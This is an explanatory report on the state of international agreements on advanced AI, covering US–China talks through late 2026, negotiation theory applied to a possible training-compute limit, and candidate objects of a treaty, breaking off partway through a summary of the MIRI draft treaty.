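# Setting the terms of international agreements on advanced AI

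## What governments have agreed so far and who decides

An international agreement on advanced AI is a commitment between governments about how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, build or use the most capable AI systems. Such commitments range from a promise to keep talking to a cap on what anyone may build, with inspectors to check compliance. Nearly everything governments have produced since 2023 is near the weaker end of that range. As of early December 2026, the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, have a dialogue on AI risks, a plan for a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and a spoken understanding about AI in military decisions. The public record contains no agreed limit on AI development and no arrangement for verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties are keeping to the rules.

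### Frontier AI and the chips behind it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A system that led the field in 2023 is ordinary by 2026, so an agreement that listed particular systems would be out of date within a year or two.

Developers train these systems by running large amounts of text, images and other data through a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. After each batch, an algorithm changes the numbers slightly to improve the output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators find it useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because more compute has tended to produce more capable systems. The link is loose, since better algorithms get the same capability from fewer operations. Even so, several governments have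 adopted rules with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties.

A cluster of five thousand chips is enough to train a model that falls under the European rule. Nvidia's H100, a chip that the American company launched in 2022 for AI work, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Real runs get perhaps 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. Five thousand H100s together therefore perform 2 × 10^18 operations a second and pass the rule's threshold of 10^25 operations after five million seconds, or 58 days. A single chip would need about 800 years. Developers at the frontier now use far more than five thousand chips.

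Chips are also easier for a state to control than the other ingredients of AI. Algorithms spread through papers and the people who know them. A handful of companies design advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Running thousands of them in one place requires a building, cooling and several megawatts of power. A government can count chips, tax them or block their export, as the United States does with exports to China.

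### Who can bind the United States and China

International lawyers call any written agreement between states a treaty if the states intend it to be legally binding, whatever its title. In American constitutional practice, a treaty is only an agreement that the president may ratify after two thirds of the senators present have voted for it. An executive agreement does not need that vote, but it binds the United States just as firmly towards the other country. The president makes some executive agreements with the approval of a simple majority in both houses of Congress, given before or after signature. He makes others under his own constitutional powers, and the weaker those powers are in the field concerned, the more vulnerable the agreement is to a court challenge or reversal by a later president.

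A political declaration creates no legal duty. A president can quickly make one in a communiqué or at a press conference, and the next president can drop it just as easily. The United States and China have so far dealt with AI through such declarations.

American law might prevent a president from using some of the quicker ways to agree to a real limit. Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, a president may not commit the country to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with authority from Congress. Nobody has tested whether a cap on training compute would count. A president who wanted to avoid Congress could argue that a commercial model is not an armament, and opponents could answer that armed forces use the same models. The leading American developers are also private companies, and a president's signature does not by itself bind them,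 so the government would need to use existing statutory powers or a new law to make them limit training.

China's cabinet, the State Council, concludes agreements with other countries. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president then ratifies those it approves. The Communist Party leadership has authority over all these bodies. Xi Jinping heads the party, the state and the Central Military Commission, so the ratification requirement is unlikely to stop an agreement he wants.

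### From Bletchley to Lima, 2023–2024

The diplomatic record on frontier AI starts in November 2023, when the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised to work together on identifying the risks. The declaration sets no threshold and imposes no duty whose breach could be detected, but it started a shared expert assessment, the International AI Safety Report, and a series of further summits. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined.

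Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California, in the same month as the Bletchley summit, to hold separate talks between their governments on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two delegations left without a joint statement or a date for another round.

The most precise result of the period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a one-sentence political declaration, and neither government defined human control or offered the other a way to check it. But unlike the later statement on military AI, it covers a narrow subject and appears in the same words in both governments' written accounts.

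### Three meetings in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Beijing meeting was mostly about trade. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment there. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* attributes an agreement to improve communication on AI risks to the Beijing and Washington meetings together, but the only part that anyone has described in detail dates from Washington.

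Expectations for the Washington talks were low. On the day they were held, 24 September, Trump said of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and added that China held the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. His claim about China is doubtful, because Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House that same day while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

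Late the next evening, the White House nevertheless announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with an exchange to follow by November. It also announced a communication channel for incidents. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks, which no one claims to have built, but the dialogue is about AI in general. Trump calls AI "super intelligence" because, as The Korea Times reported, he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

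Both governments confirmed the incident channel on 26 September and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel restricts nobody's research, so it fits with Trump's wish to leave AI where it is. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel needs those terms to work, because without them a government whose developer has lost control of a system can decide afterwards that the event did not qualify. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, eight weeks later, the details were still due "in the coming days", according to a Brazilian report, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

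Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and the lead American official on China, gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose. In a speech on 10 November, he said it should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange, which so far is only an American official's expectation, would go further than anything the Geneva talks of 2024 produced.

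### What the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November produced two claims about AI, and both rest mainly on American speech.

The first concerns military decisions. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same answer he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. A rule on any military decision would cover a drone's choice of target and perhaps the routing of supplies, but a rule on major actions might cover neither. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds would meet it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge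 of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That sentence is about AI as a whole, and the account doesn't mention military decisions. It is compatible with Bessent's version, but a negotiator who wanted to hold China to that version would have no Chinese text to cite. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's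 recommendation.

The second claim concerns guardrails for AI in general. Trump told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what a minimal basis meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters. Stories that the leaders agreed "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen appear to come from this exchange. At the White House the next day, Trump said that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would take place or how the guardrails would apply. Xinhua reported that the two countries would strengthen "communication and coordination" on AI, but did not mention guardrails. The safest reading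 is that Trump has announced an intention to negotiate and that Xi has not publicly ruled it out.

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration on nuclear risks. According to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Here too they agreed to hold a dialogue, this time on reducing the nuclear danger.

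As of early December, a fourth Trump–Xi meeting is expected at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in the middle of the month. AsiaOne reported that the meeting would probably have to deal with the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, so AI may not be a priority. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had removed much of the substance from the G20's own agenda. Any AI result from Miami is therefore more likely to come from Trump and Xi than from the G20 as a whole.

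### What each government wants and refuses

Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, or anything meant to control or stifle it, and would not allow it. VOA reported that in the same remarks he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that call for care. Within two days he was promising joint guardrails with China. This may be plain inconsistency, which would fit his record. He may also have meant "globalist" literally, rejecting rules from international bodies while leaving room for a deal between two powers. His remark that the United States and China are the only leading players, with America ahead, supports the second reading, as does his phrase "the two of us". But he has not said which restrictions on American developers he would accept in return for Chinese ones, and a negotiator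 would need to know that.

Bessent wants both cooperation on shared dangers and an American lead, which he calls the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, similarly told Global Times that the United States aims to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

Xi has publicly called for human control of AI and closer coordination, which are broad enough to fit almost any agreement. He has not publicly offered to limit Chinese AI training or chips, or to allow inspection of either. China's firmest and most detailed demand is that the United States stop tightening export controls on chips.

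That dispute intensified just before the Shenzhen meeting. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules against remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rules aim to close a gap in the older controls, which let Chinese companies rent time in other countries on chips they could not import. Global Times (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Beijing could use minerals as leverage because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November.

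China may still buy chips below the frontier under licence, the most advanced being Nvidia's H200, which pairs the H100's processor design with more memory. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s while China builds its own chips, and that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Trump said on 20 November that he wants China to get only "older chips" and could accept selling it none, though he conceded that China would then make its own. At the same briefing he said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which would affect allies as well as China.

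Some of the same American officials handle AI talks with China and chip export controls. Bessent set up the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, and his Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule that the Commerce Department issued, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured chip sales to China. So did Jensen Huang, who attended the Beijing and Washington summits as head of Nvidia and resigned in November over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Bessent's role in both areas suits a Chinese negotiator, who can discuss AI risk and chips with the same official. It also gives Beijing a reason to hold back on AI risk until Washington gives ground on chips. Bessent insists that competition does not affect the military understanding, and no Chinese official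 has publicly linked AI risk to chips. If China did link them, the American side would have to decide whether export controls are negotiable.

### The rest of the world

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members assess evidence but do not prescribe policy. The dialogue has sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. An American official told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI, and in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. China supports a leading role for the UN and in 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

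One binding treaty on AI exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The parties must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not cover national defence or limit how capable an AI system may be. The United States signed it under Biden but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

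States other than the United States and China differ among themselves in their positions on AI. The European Union regulates frontier models within its own market. Many developing countries care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it, and China has sought their support with a UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that goes into them, so a limit on computing agreed between the United States and China would probably still need Dutch and South Korean help.

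### Talk, notification, conduct and limits

Governments have variously committed to meet, to warn each other, to behave in a certain way, or not to develop AI past a certain point.

| Kind | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Bletchley Declaration and later summits; US–China dialogue of September 2026; UN panel and Global Dialogue | A public agenda or regular timetable for the US–China dialogue |
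| Notification | US–China incident channel, agreed in September 2026 | The incidents that trigger it; what each side must report |
| Conduct | Human control over nuclear use (2024, in both written accounts); humans in military decisions (2026, spoken, from the American side) | A definition of human control; a text for the 2026 understanding; verification |
| Limits | None between the United States and China | A subject, a threshold, verification, consequences for a breach |

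The table omits Trump's joint guardrails because nobody has said whether they would restrict conduct or development. The existing limits are unilateral. The European Union sets duties for its own market, and the United States restricts the chips that reach China. American export controls probably slow Chinese AI training more than any declaration has, but China never agreed to them and has received nothing in return. The United States could offer to loosen the controls in a negotiation, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make that offer less valuable each year.

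## When a deal exists that both sides prefer to none

The United States and China can each refuse a limit on AI, so any agreed limit needs terms that both prefer to no limit. If no such terms exist, even skilled diplomats cannot secure an agreement.

A party's no-deal outcome is what it expects to get if there is no agreement. Its reservation value is the worst terms it would still prefer to that outcome. A homeowner with a firm offer of $300,000 from one buyer has no reason to take $290,000 from another. The zone of agreement is the set of terms that every necessary party prefers to its no-deal outcome. Linkpress' *The ZOPA Strategy* credits the idea of this zone to Howard Raiffa's 1982 book *The Art and Science of Negotiation*. If the second buyer can pay at most $280,000, there is no zone. Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation* explains that the two will not settle unless at least one of them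 changes their limit.

What each side gets without a deal can depend on the other side, though people often picture it as an independent outside option. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, warns that this picture suits a house buyer, who can go to another seller, much better than it suits a married couple or a supplier with one indispensable customer. The United States and China are like the couple, because America's no-deal outcome depends on how fast China trains new models, and China's depends partly on American export controls. Sebenius adds that no-deal outcomes often shift during a negotiation as the parties learn things. In AI, the release of one surprisingly good model could shift them.

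### A race for a prize

Suppose that two countries are racing to build an AI system worth 100 to whoever gets there first. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Both think the leader has a 0.7 chance of winning and the follower 0.3, unless the race ends in a catastrophe that costs each side 100 and leaves no prize. They put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2. Racing is then worth:

- to the leader, 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 36
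- to the follower, 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 4

A deal would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.05 and split the prize. If the leader's share is s, the deal is worth 95s − 5 to the leader and 95(1 − s) − 5 to the follower. Without a deal, the leader gets 36 and the follower gets 4. The leader therefore prefers a deal if its share is above about 0.43, and the follower prefers one if the leader's share is below about 0.91. Any share between those figures is in the zone of agreement, and together the two countries gain 45 from a deal.

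Countries can't divide the benefits of AI directly, but they can agree to unequal limits. *The Purposes of Arms Control* recounts that the United States and Britain imposed a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength on Japan between the world wars. A similar ratio for AI chips would roughly set s.

Suppose instead that the leader puts its own chance of winning at 0.9 and the follower puts its own at 0.6. Both put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.02 without a deal and 0.01 with one. The leader now needs at least 0.88 of the prize, but the follower will let it have at most 0.42, so there is no longer a zone of agreement. Changing one belief at a time shows which change eliminated it.

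| Each side's estimate of its own chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe without and with a deal | Least the leader needs | Most the follower allows | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.91 | Wide |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Narrow |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.71 | Narrow |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.42 | None |

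Overconfidence shrinks the zone but does not close it, and neither does a low risk of catastrophe. Together they close it. In this example, a zone exists when

3 × (fall in the chance of catastrophe) ≥ (excess confidence) × (chance of no catastrophe without a deal)

Excess confidence is the amount by which the two estimates of winning add up to more than 1. The 3 comes from the size of the catastrophe, which destroys a prize of 100 and takes another 200 from the two sides. With high risk and overconfidence, the left side of the inequality is 0.45 and the right side is 0.40, so a deal is just possible. With low risk and overconfidence, the figures are 0.03 and 0.49, so no deal is possible.

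Shared evidence can therefore create a zone of possible agreement. If two overconfident countries learned that the risk of catastrophe was really 0.2, and that a deal would cut it to 0.05, they could reach an agreement without settling which was ahead. But evidence can also remove the zone. If the countries first put the risk at 0.2 and good evidence lowered their estimate to 0.02, they would be right to stop negotiating, at least on these numbers. Someone who wants a treaty therefore can't assume that more safety research will help bring one about.

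The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. Suppose the overconfident countries still think a deal would only cut the risk from 0.02 to 0.01, but that each would lose 2,400 in a catastrophe instead of 100. That loss is just large enough for the zone to reappear. A government that takes human extinction seriously might easily use a figure that large, while one that imagines a bad cyberattack would not.

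In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that countries willing to negotiate a limit would see the risk from AI as comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s. Part of the evidence is a public statement to that effect, signed by leading figures in AI from the United States and China. The signatories don't run governments, though, and Trump's enthusiasm for the technology suggests that he puts the risk much lower than they do.

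### Missing, hidden and unenforceable deals

After years of failed talks over Iran's nuclear programme, Sebenius and Singh (2012), in *Is a Nuclear Deal with Iran Possible?*, asked whether there was any deal both sides would accept. They separated this from the question of how best to negotiate, because changing tactics is useless if no such deal exists. In that case, their remedy was to make Iran's no-deal options worse and a deal more valuable to its government. Iran and six world powers announced a comprehensive agreement on 14 July 2015, according to the Wilson Center, an American research institute. A mutually acceptable deal was therefore possible by then, but we can't tell from the agreement whether outside pressure had made it possible or whether one was already possible in 2012.

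Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a deal exists because governments have good reasons to hide their reservation values. In the first version of the race, a leader that would settle for 0.43 has reason to insist on 0.85. If the follower insists on keeping at least 0.4 for itself, the two will fail to reach a deal that would have made both much better off. Honest mistakes have the same effect. A follower that wrongly believes the leader would never take less than 0.95 won't make an offer.

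Sebenius writes that a "no" can be a tactic to get better terms, a way to buy time to improve one's position outside the negotiations, or final. Any of these could explain why Xi has not publicly offered to limit Chinese training. He may be waiting for an American concession on chips or for China to make better chips of its own, or he may prefer the race to a deal.

Openly wanting a deal can also weaken a government's position. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that a government that looks eager for arms control invites its rival to demand concessions in some other dispute. He also argues that the more Americans stress the importance of the existing hotline between Washington and Beijing, the more China can signal resolve by not answering it. The planned AI incident channel could have the same problem.

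A zone that both sides can see can also be useless if neither trusts the other to keep its word. In the race, if both countries expect secret racing to continue, the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.2 after they sign, and the zone shrinks to the single share of 0.70, at which neither gains anything. Inspection can help if it detects cheating without exposing too much.

Some promises are hard to believe even when inspection works. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, analyses the fear that a partner will grow stronger through a deal and later use that strength for threats or extortion, which it cannot credibly promise not to do. Fearon found little evidence that this fear blocked the trade deals he looked at. It is a more plausible obstacle to AI deals, because an army can use the same models as a business.

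### Why patience can delay a deal

Governments can agree that a zone exists, trust each other to comply, and still fail to sign because they want different deals within it. In the first version of the race, moving from one end of the zone to the other is worth 45. Fearon built a model of how this disagreement over terms interacts with the enforcement problem.

In the model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. They hold out until one gives in, and both bear the cost of having no agreement while they wait. Once they have agreed, either can cheat, and it profits until the other side notices and responds. Cooperation then ends for good. A state will comply if

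rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, and Δ is how long the other side takes to detect cheating and respond. The yearly gain from undetected cheating is a, the yearly benefit of the deal is z, and the yearly cost once cooperation has collapsed is c. If a is 2 and z and c are both 0.5, a state that discounts the future at 10 percent a year will comply when the other side would catch it within about five years. At 50 percent, it will comply only if it would be caught within one year.

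A long future makes agreements easier to enforce, as earlier theorists of cooperation had argued, but Fearon adds that it also makes states bargain harder. A better deal is worth more if it will last for decades, and a patient state loses less by waiting for it. In one of his examples, a state does 20 percent better by getting its preferred terms than by accepting the other side's. If both states discount the future at 10 percent, they have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year in the slowest equilibrium (stable pattern of play). With a discount rate of 5 percent, the same formula gives a 39 percent chance.

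In June 1955, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up that bargaining power for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials of the time preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could get, which would mean that no deal existed that both sides preferred to none. Fearon thinks the officials were holding out for better terms. Bessent's low opinion of Chinese chipmakers gives Washington a similar reason to wait, and China's growing chip industry gives Beijing one too.

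The model allows only two possible deals, while real negotiators can also agree on terms in between. Fearon concedes that theory is inconclusive about delay when such compromises are possible, and that he had no good way to measure how much leaders discount the future. His cases make the argument plausible but don't really test it.

Advanced AI may also make agreements harder to enforce. The threat to end cooperation deters cheating only if the victim can still respond effectively after the other side cheats. Fearon notes that this deterrent may fail in civil wars, because a faction that seizes power can permanently weaken its opponents. If secret AI training could give one country a decisive lead, the deterrent could fail between states for the same reason.

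States can ease the bargaining by agreeing for a shorter time. Fearon finds that states settle sooner, on average, if the gains from cooperating will last only a few years. They would have less reason to hold out for better terms on a three-year cap on training than on a permanent one. But they would also have less future cooperation to lose, which would make cheating more tempting towards the end.

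Fearon also expects governments to avoid serious bargaining when they think a deal would be unenforceable. They might discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague, or not talk at all. The US–China record on AI, with its undefined guardrails, looks a lot like the vague option, but the early stages of a serious negotiation would look much the same.

### Chips, shared benefits and the size of the American lead

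A side payment is something of value that one party gives another, outside the main subject of the deal, to make the deal acceptable. Chips are the obvious candidate for a side payment in an agreement on advanced AI.

In the first version of the race, if the only cap inspectors could check left the leader with 0.95 of the prize, the follower would refuse the deal because it would be about 4 worse off than if it raced. The leader would be 49 better off, so it could offer the follower export licences worth 5 to the follower and still be far better off than if it raced. Side payments like this are useful when the main terms can't be adjusted finely enough.

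Linked issues help less when no split gives both sides a deal they prefer to none. With low risk and overconfidence, the two countries together want 46 more than a deal can give them. Handing over chips would not reduce that gap if the leader lost as much as the follower gained. A linked issue reduces the gap only if the receiver gains more than the giver loses. Access to the benefits of AI might meet this condition, because once a developer has trained a medical model, running it for hospitals in another country is fairly cheap. Chips are a harder case, because Washington counts the military use of each one as a loss.

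Chips that arrive before a limit takes effect improve China's no-deal outcome, so China could take them and then ask for more. Licences that are granted a year at a time and end if the agreement ends would avoid most of this problem.

Tighter export controls directly change the outcome each side can expect without a deal. Suppose they raise the leader's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.8. If both sides accept that estimate, the zone moves from 0.43–0.91 to 0.52–0.99, which is better for the leader but no wider. If the follower thinks it will soon make its own chips and still puts its chance at 0.3, only the leader demands more, so the zone narrows. Sebenius and Singh recommended combining pressure on Iran with a more valuable deal, and export controls provide only the pressure.

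A larger lead has a similar effect. In an even race with the same risks, the leader's share could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. If both sides gave the leader a 0.9 chance of winning, the range would start at 0.60, and the follower would accept a deal that gave it none of the prize to avoid the catastrophe. But a leader that far ahead might be able to slow down by itself and still win, and if that cut the risk to 0.05, a deal would add nothing.

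Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and says the incentives to sign may depend sensitively on this gap. Seven months is probably too short a lead for the United States to feel safe slowing down alone. With a gap this small, both countries can also believe they will win, and that belief can rule out any deal that both would prefer to none.

Once negotiations include chips, either side can also bring in tariffs, minerals or Taiwan, and a dispute over any of them can then hold up the agreement on AI. The arithmetic does not include this risk of linking issues.

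### Getting a deal approved at home

Trump and Xi could agree on terms and still be unable to carry them out. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. A country's win-set is the set of terms that could get approval at home. An agreement has to fall within both countries' win-sets, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely.

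A small win-set can help a negotiator, though. During the talks on the Panama Canal, Jimmy Carter's secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A president who planned to seek Senate approval for a limit on AI could truthfully tell Beijing the same thing. The risk is that the win-set becomes so small that no deal is acceptable to both countries. Weisiger finds it hard to imagine an arms control agreement that a significant faction in Congress would not oppose.

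An executive agreement made on the president's own authority avoids the Senate but gives up that argument. Beijing might also offer less for it, since a later president could reverse it. Putnam describes a compromise on trade. After Congress failed to approve part of an earlier trade deal, a 1974 law guaranteed future agreements a straight yes-or-no vote. A similar law for AI would make American promises more believable without requiring two thirds of the Senate.

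Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a leader makes a promise in good faith but cannot get it approved. The other side may find this hard to tell from cheating, particularly since a leader who has changed his mind can blame his legislature.

An agreement can depend on groups that never vote on it. Putnam notes that in 1930 Japan's constitution was understood to give the military a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. In China, the armed forces, the ministries that promote AI and the companies that run data centres would all have to carry out an agreement that Xi wanted, and any of them could delay it. Because China's formal checks are weak, Xi also can't convincingly say that he would accept a proposal but might not get it approved at home, as an American president who needs 67 senators can. American negotiators may therefore push him harder.

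Putnam argues that ratification has in effect failed if labour unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated. American developers could similarly obstruct a training cap by fighting it in court. Putnam also expects groups that face large, concentrated losses to have special influence, and few groups would lose as much from a cap as the companies it restrained.

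International deals can change these domestic line-ups. In the late 1970s, West Germany and Japan resisted American calls to stimulate their economies, while Congress blocked Carter's energy programme. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to a stimulus of 1 percent of national output, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and Carter promised to free domestic oil prices. The governments carried out almost all of these commitments. Putnam argues that a powerful minority within each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, and that the summit helped that minority prevail. A limit on AI would probably need such minorities in both Washington and Beijing.

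The chip trade offers one way to build a coalition. A cap on training would reduce American chipmakers' orders at home, but they might oppose it less if it came with licences to sell to China. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage because the agreement gives domestic groups something domestic politics alone could not.

Disagreement at home can even help a negotiator by leaving more than one possible deal. Suppose that 45 percent of the people whose approval counts want a training cap but would rather have no agreement than a rule on military AI. Another 45 percent have the opposite preference, and the remaining 10 percent would accept either. Each proposal then beats no agreement by 55 to 45. If 90 percent wanted the cap and rejected the military rule, only the cap would be possible.

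Supporters of a deal can also back it for different reasons. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the Nixon administration's 1972 treaty on missile defences served people who wanted disarmament, a stable balance or an American advantage. An AI limit might similarly attract senators who fear losing control of AI and senators who want to lock in a lead over China. The second group would have to keep fairly quiet about that aim during the talks.

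### What voters might support

Finke considers public support for limiting AI development plausible in the United States and Britain, citing surveys from 2023 and 2025, but says data for most other countries is sparse. The surveys predate the three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026, so they can't show what people think of the guardrails Trump now promises. General support for limits is also weak evidence of support for any particular treaty.

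Poll questions about the same treaty might well produce different majorities depending on their wording. "Should the government slow down AI?" leaves out other countries and any disadvantage to the United States. "Should the United States give up its lead in AI?" includes only the disadvantage. A pollster could instead ask, "Should the United States stop at an agreed level if China does too, and lets inspectors check?"

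The most useful question would state the limit, say that foreign inspectors would visit American data centres, and ask people to choose between that deal and no deal. Putnam stresses that ratification offers only this choice, because changing the terms means reopening talks with the other country. Someone who thinks a treaty is too weak may still vote for it if the alternative is no treaty.

A treaty might not be approved even if a majority sincerely supports it. People who mildly support a limit are less likely to act than a company that stands to lose billions from it, and Putnam warns that publicity often brings in groups that are less worried about the consequences of having no deal. Woodrow Wilson crossed the country by train in 1919 to rally voters behind the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate still rejected it.

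## What an agreement could limit

Nobody can measure the danger of an AI system well enough for a treaty to limit it directly, so negotiators have to limit a proxy, such as the amount of computing used in training. A good proxy would rise and fall with the danger, be visible to the other country, and place its burden on people who can bear it, but no proxy proposed so far does all three.

| Object of the limit | Does it track the danger? | Can the other side see it? | Who pays most? |
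|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less each year as algorithms improve | Large runs need large sites, but outsiders can't easily tell what a site is doing | Frontier developers, most of them American |
| Number and location of chips | More loosely, since the same chips run harmless services | Large sites yes, small ones hardly | Chipmakers and data-centre owners |
| Tested capabilities | Closely, if the tests are good | Only with access to the model | Developers of the strongest models |
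| AI research | Closely in the long run | Hardly, since a few people can do some of it on ordinary computers | Researchers, and countries trying to catch up |
| Automated AI research | Closely, if automation greatly speeds up progress | Hardly, since it happens inside companies | The developers furthest ahead |
| Deployment | Only for harm that follows release | Public products yes, internal use no | Developers and their customers |
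| Military use | Only for dangers in war | Hardly | Armed forces |

A limit on tested capabilities seems best in theory. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer one. They propose limiting computing instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Testing after training is too late if the worry is that someone will steal the model or its developer will lose control of it.

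A capability limit also needs a unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A treaty could in principle set a ceiling of 3. But a single score doesn't show a model's particular strengths. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better at coding than their overall score predicted and worse on a test with images. A model could likewise stay under the ceiling and still be unusually good at helping someone design a virus.

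Limits on deployment and military use cover only part of the danger. A company can run a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a rule about release would not cover those months. Requiring human control over weapons might prevent an accidental war, but it would not help if a laboratory lost control of a civilian system.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In November 2025 they published a complete draft treaty with commentary. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that ran it.

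The draft treats training differently depending on its size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
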